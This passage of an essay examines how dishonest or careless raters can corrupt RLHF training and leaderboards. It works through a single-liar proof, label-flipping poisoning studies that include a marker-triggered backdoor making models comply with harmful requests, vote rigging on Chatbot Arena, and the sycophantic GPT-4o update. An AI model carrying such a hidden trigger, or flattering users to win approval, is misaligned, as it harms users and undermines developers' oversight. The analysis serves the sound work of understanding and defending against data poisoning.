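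None of the evidence above comes from a rater who set out to steer a commercial model, and it doesn't show how often raters try to. If a thorough search found no documented case, the reason could be that raters don't try, since most have little to gain and could lose their jobs, or that nobody notices when they do.

Suppose one of 40 raters reverses 5% of their choices, and the developer checks 300 comparisons from each rater against a colleague's. If honest raters agree with each other 72.6% of the time and the threshold wrongly flags 5% of them, the check would flag the dishonest rater only about 23% of the time. It would also flag about two honest raters. A flagged rater would therefore have roughly a one in ten chance of being the dishonest one, and the developer would probably attribute the low score to carelessness.

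The first reading is probably right for most raters, but the second is hard to rule out for the few with large stakes. A developer could test the second reading by secretly paying some raters to steer the model towards a chosen behaviour, then counting how many its checks catch. If the checks caught nearly all of them, the lack of known cases would be good evidence that raters are honest.

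## How much damage one strategic rater can do

Even if very few raters try to steer a model, one who does could matter a great deal if the possible harm is large enough. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one published training method, a single strategic rater in a pool of any size can eliminate almost all the value the raters would have got from the best model.

### The worst case in theory

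The proof concerns Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that Zhong, Deng and colleagues proposed in 2024. The developer fits a separate reward model to each rater's comparisons, then trains the language model to maximise the sum of the raters' scores, using cautious estimates where data is scarce. Adding up scores gives more influence to raters who seem to care more, so raters have a reason to exaggerate.

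Two raters judge two responses, A and B. The first rater values A at 0.5 and B at 0.75, and the second values A at 0.5 and B at 0. If both are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. But A has a feature that B lacks and that the first rater doesn't care about. If this rater pretends to dislike it, A's apparent value to them drops to 0, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first rater gains 0.25 from the change, while the second loses 0.5.

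The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to do as well as possible for the rater who benefits least. In the example for this method, the second rater values A at 0.5 and B at 0.375, and the lie again replaces A with B. This time the liar gains 0.25 and the second rater loses only 0.125, so the lie raises the total value but lowers the value to the worst-off rater.

The extreme case requires a feature that no rater cares about. Suppose 40 honest raters value response A at about 0.25 each, or just under 10 in total, and get nothing from B. The forty-first rater gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. B also has an odd layout that none of the 41 likes or dislikes. The forty-first rater pretends to like the layout as much as the method allows, which is 10 in this example. B's apparent total is now slightly higher than A's, so the developer trains the model to give B, and the real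 total falls from almost 10 to 0.01.

Raters only pick between responses, so they show how strongly they prefer one by how consistently they pick it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who values A above B by 0.25 picks A 56% of the time, while someone who values A above B by 10 picks it more than 99.99% of the time. A rater who wants to exaggerate a preference for the odd layout only has to pick it every time.

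Hiring more raters doesn't rule out this result, because the proof allows honest raters to have weaker preferences in a larger pool. If 400 honest raters each value A at 0.025, their total is still 10, and one liar can still outweigh them all.

Real raters may well care more than that. If the 40 honest raters valued A at 2 each, their total would be 80, and a false claim of 10 would change nothing. More generally, if the estimates are accurate and no rater can claim more than 10 for or against a response, one self-interested lie can lower the real total by at most 20. That is about 0.5 per rater in a pool of 41 and 0.05 in a pool of 401. A larger pool therefore does limit the average loss, though not the fraction of the value that raters can lose. (The proposition describes the loss as an average per rater, but its proof adds up the raters' values without dividing by their number.)

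The proof also assumes unlimited data and preferences that are weighted sums of known features. To use the lie, a rater would have to find a feature that nobody cares about and guess how strongly the others prefer A.

Ordinary RLHF is harder to exploit in this way because it fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons. Suppose all 41 raters make the same number of comparisons between A and B. The 40 honest raters pick A 56% of the time, and the liar, by always picking B, lowers the overall rate only to 55%. Five of the 41 would have to lie to put B ahead.

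In the extreme case, the liar destroys about a thousand times as much value as they gain. Even a small disincentive to lie would deter a rater who just wants a slightly better model, but not one who wants to do damage.

### What happens when researchers corrupt the labels

Poisoning experiments test how much a given fraction of false labels harms a real language model. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) reversed 5% of the labels in two public datasets to make models write longer answers. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model.

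On a safety dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, the models' answers became 25% to 44% longer on average. On Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons, they became 55% to 163% longer. The 163% figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 55 percentage points. Each answer's increase is measured relative to its original length, so prompts that used to get very short answers have a large effect on the average.

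Kusaka and colleagues then looked for a smaller set of reversals that would have a similar effect. On Anthropic's data, they reversed 20% to 30% fewer labels, or 3.5% to 4% of the total, and the answers still became 27% to 127% longer.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous change in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. Using the harmlessness portion of Anthropic's data, they tried to make Llama 3 and three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a particular marker. On the smallest Qwen model, with DPO, reversing 2% of the comparisons made the model comply with every marked request in the test. Smaller fractions had less effect. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning instead of DPO, even reversing 5% had no meaningful effect.

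That protection failed when they also corrupted some of the worked examples used to train the language model before the comparisons. With reinforcement learning, neither kind of corruption did much alone, but together they made the model comply with marked requests. With DPO, corrupting 0.5% of the refusal examples, about 22 out of 4,500, cut the fraction of comparisons they had to corrupt for a nearly complete effect from 2% to 1% or less.

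A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only responses the model already produces. Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that moderate training hardly changes a behaviour the starting model almost never shows. Corrupted examples could make the behaviour common enough for a corrupted reward model to reinforce it.

Earlier experiments reported effects from even smaller fractions. According to *SAFER* (2025), a paper on safety in reward models, researchers in 2024 used DPO to embed harmful hidden behaviour by corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons, and others manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of the labels.

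Theory gives no single threshold for all attacks. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that misleading RLHF by adding false comparisons may take many of them, and a 2026 method that needs to reverse only a small, carefully chosen set. Both can be right, since some changes to a model's behaviour are much easier to cause than others.

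### Converting fractions into people

One or two people can supply a few percent of a dataset, so a corrupted fraction of that size can come from them alone. The table uses two pools from earlier. One has 40 raters with equal shares, roughly as for InstructGPT. In the other, one rater supplies 10% of the data, the average share among WebGPT's top five raters.

| Fraction of labels corrupted | In a pool of 40 equal raters | For one rater with a 10% share | Out of Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons |
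|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 12% of one rater's work | 3% of their work | about 480 |
| 0.5% | 20% of one rater's work | 5% of their work | about 800 |
| 2% | 80% of one rater's work | 20% of their work | about 3,200 |
| 5% | all the work of two raters | 50% of their work | about 8,000 |

On these numbers alone, one person could have supplied enough false labels for any of the experiments. But a rater who wants to avoid detection can't reverse every choice. Reversing only 5% of them is much harder to catch, but it corrupts just 0.125% of the dataset if the rater labeled 2.5% of it, or 0.5% if the rater labeled 10%.

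Kusaka and colleagues call a rater who can change only the labels arguably the most realistic attacker, but they give this attacker access to the whole labelled dataset, which a rater in a pool wouldn't have. They reversed roughly 8,000 labels in Anthropic's data and could pick them from anywhere in it. If a developer assigned comparisons at random, a rater with a 10% share would judge about 800 of those 8,000, and two of 40 equal raters would judge about 400 between them. These raters could reverse other labels instead, but probably with less effect per label.

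According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), changing labels is harder than adding comparisons because the attacker can't create new pairs of responses, and because it is hard to predict how reversing one label will affect the trained model. A researcher with the full dataset can estimate that effect, but a rater normally doesn't have the other raters' labels or the model.

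Some goals need little planning, however. Suppose a rater with a 10% share would honestly pick the longer answer half the time but decides to pick it every time. This changes 5% of the labels, the same fraction as in the length experiment, and the rater doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the dataset. The effect would probably be smaller than in the experiment, because nobody selected these labels for their influence, but all the changes would favour longer answers.

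Sanderson and colleagues reversed randomly chosen comparisons, so their 2% figure doesn't depend on finding the most influential ones. But they also put the marker in the prompts, which a rater who only labels assigned prompts can't do. Converting 2% of the data to 80% of one rater's work is therefore misleading for most labelling jobs. It is more realistic for Anthropic's early raters, who wrote their own prompts. WebGPT's contractors supplied both demonstrations and comparisons, so one person could have corrupted both stages of training.

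Collecting several labels for each comparison further limits the damage a dishonest rater can do, because other raters can outvote them. Someone who supplies 5% of the labels might then corrupt far less than 5% of the training data.

### Rare prompts and general changes

A few labels can cause narrow harm when no other rater covers the same kind of prompt. On common topics, a rater who supplies 2% of a dataset's labels competes with the raters who supply the other 98%. But if nobody else's prompts contain the marker, that rater supplies all the evidence about marked prompts. The same thing can happen without bad intent when one person judges every question about mixing medicines.

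A general change has to overcome other people's choices, but it affects far more conversations. Suppose a model answers a billion prompts a week. A harmful behaviour that appears on one prompt in a million would affect 1,000 answers, while a change that makes 1% of all answers worse would affect 10 million. The 1,000 answers could still do more damage if, for example, they contained dangerous doses and the 10 million were only too long.

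General changes are also easier to find. A developer who compares the old and new models on a few hundred ordinary prompts will probably notice that answers have doubled in length, but will almost certainly miss a behaviour that appears on one prompt in a million. The number of affected labels is therefore a poor measure of damage, which also depends on how severe each bad answer is and how long the problem lasts.

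### Leaderboards with many voters

Public leaderboards draw on far more people than a typical rater pool, but a few votes can still change which model ranks first. Removing two votes was enough on Chatbot Arena, though that is an extreme case. Huang and colleagues also tested rankings of other kinds of AI systems and, for comparison, a history of professional basketball games.

| Ranking | Votes or games | Number removed to change first place | Percentage |
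|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Image understanding | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Web design | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Web search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Chatbot Arena had 17 times as many votes as MT-bench, but the share of votes needed to change its leader was nearly 800 times smaller. This was because the model that rose to first place already had a score very close to its rival's. A shortage of data about the leading models wasn't the cause, since the new leader had taken part in more comparisons than any other model. A ranking also places one model above another even when their scores barely differ, so a tiny change in scores can change the order.

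These numbers come from a search for the most influential votes after everyone had voted. A dishonest voter can't remove other people's votes or know in advance which ones will matter, so adding votes is a more realistic threat. As Huang and colleagues summarise it, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) showed that adding a few hundred votes to about 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking.

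Careless votes do much less harm than deliberate ones because random votes mostly cancel out, while deliberate votes all favour the same model. In another study that Huang and colleagues describe, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Ten percent of 1.7 million would be 170,000 votes, hundreds of times more than the deliberate attack used.

Unlike raters who work through assigned prompts, leaderboard voters also choose their own, so they can distort a ranking without casting dishonest votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) simulates this by adding up to 10,000 votes, about 10% of the dataset, each copied from a real result on a kind of prompt that the favoured model handles well. If developers later reuse the prompts to test new models, those tests will also favour models similar to the promoted one.

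A false ranking harms people less directly than a badly trained model does. It may lead users or companies to pick a slightly worse model, but it doesn't change how any model behaves unless developers train on the votes or design their models to win them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback helped make a model sycophantic in April 2025, apparently without anyone trying to manipulate it. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

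The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the problem. This was an early assessment, and the ratings were not necessarily the main cause, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

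About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Only some of them would have rated answers, but even a small fraction would far outnumber 40 contractors, so one user's share of the ratings was probably negligible. The feedback could still do damage because many users preferred the same kind of answer.

OpenAI's choice of weights mattered far more than any one user's ratings. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher. The frank answer leads by 0.10 if user feedback has 30% of the total weight, but the flattering answer leads by 0.10 if it has 50%. A developer can therefore reverse the result by changing the weight, even if every user's ratings stay the same. The company disclosed neither the real weights nor the number of people whose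 ratings it used.

Meta's experience suggests one way such a bias arises. Nie and colleagues found that users of its character models typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A reward model trained on those ratings can learn to score pleasantries highly. Users also tended to rate the final answer rather than an earlier question that clarified what they wanted, so the reward model scored long answers above useful questions. The team did not train directly on these signals and used them only as extra scores when ranking candidate responses.

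OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Asking more users the same question would not have helped, because their short-term approval was part of the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the positive results.

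### When large numbers protect the outcome

A large pool protects best against independent errors. Suppose each rater leans towards or away from cautious answers by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average lean then has a standard deviation of 1.6 points with 40 raters and 0.16 points with 4,000. But if all the raters also lean 3 points towards flattering answers, the average keeps that 3-point lean in either pool.

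Large numbers also protect against one strategic rater when three conditions hold: that person has a small share, other people judge similar prompts, and the honest majority is clear. Careless raters can weaken this protection even though they have no preferred outcome. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study comparisons from ordinary users, who know their own questions well but have no particular reason to judge the answers carefully. In their model, a user picks the first response with probability

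$$\frac12 + \eta\left(p-\frac12\right)$$

where $p$ is the rate at which fully attentive users would pick it and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicks to 1 for full attention. If $p$ is 60% and average attentiveness is 0.2, users pick the first response 52% of the time. The majority is still right, but it is now a near-tie, and the share of the labels that a strategic rater needs to reverse it falls from 16.7% to 3.8%.

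More data gives a more precise estimate of that 52%, but doesn't raise it to 60%. To raise it, a developer has to identify attentive users. Cai and Li propose showing users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, then keeping labels from those who prefer the stronger model often enough. This removes many random clicks, but it could also remove careful users who prefer the weaker model's style.

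A reward model can disagree with even a clear human majority. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests models that predict human preferences, using pairs of answers that differ in features such as length or flattery. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The pairs focus on known weaknesses, so this is not an error rate for ordinary conversations. The likely cause is that such features are more common in the preferred answers in the training data, so a model can learn to reward them instead of the quality people wanted. Collecting more comparisons with the same pattern would reinforce the mistake.

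### The worst that one ballot can do

If one vote decides an election between two candidates, the worst effect is that the worse candidate wins. With more candidates, a vote can at worst help elect the worst of those who are close to winning. The harm may still be enormous if that person starts a war, but one dishonest voter can't add a candidate or secretly change what a candidate will do in office.

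A rater's labels affect responses that nobody has compared. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, the corrupted labels taught models to behave dangerously on prompts with a marker and were meant to leave behaviour on other prompts unchanged. The nearest equivalent in an election would be a single voter giving a candidate a secret instruction to act differently on one subject.

A rater who supplies a large share of the ratings is also far more likely than a voter to decide a close contest, though which style of answer wins usually matters far less than who runs a country.

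Developers can usually correct a mistake sooner than voters, who may have to wait years to remove a bad government. OpenAI began replacing the sycophantic GPT-4o three days after completing its release, and the replacement took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act quickly because the change was obvious in ordinary conversations, but a behaviour limited to rare prompts could persist until someone notices it.

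A developer can also refuse to release a model that tests badly, whereas election officials have to accept a valid result even if they think voters chose badly. The developer therefore has a chance to stop a harmful rater's work from reaching the public, if someone tests for the right problem and the company acts on the results.
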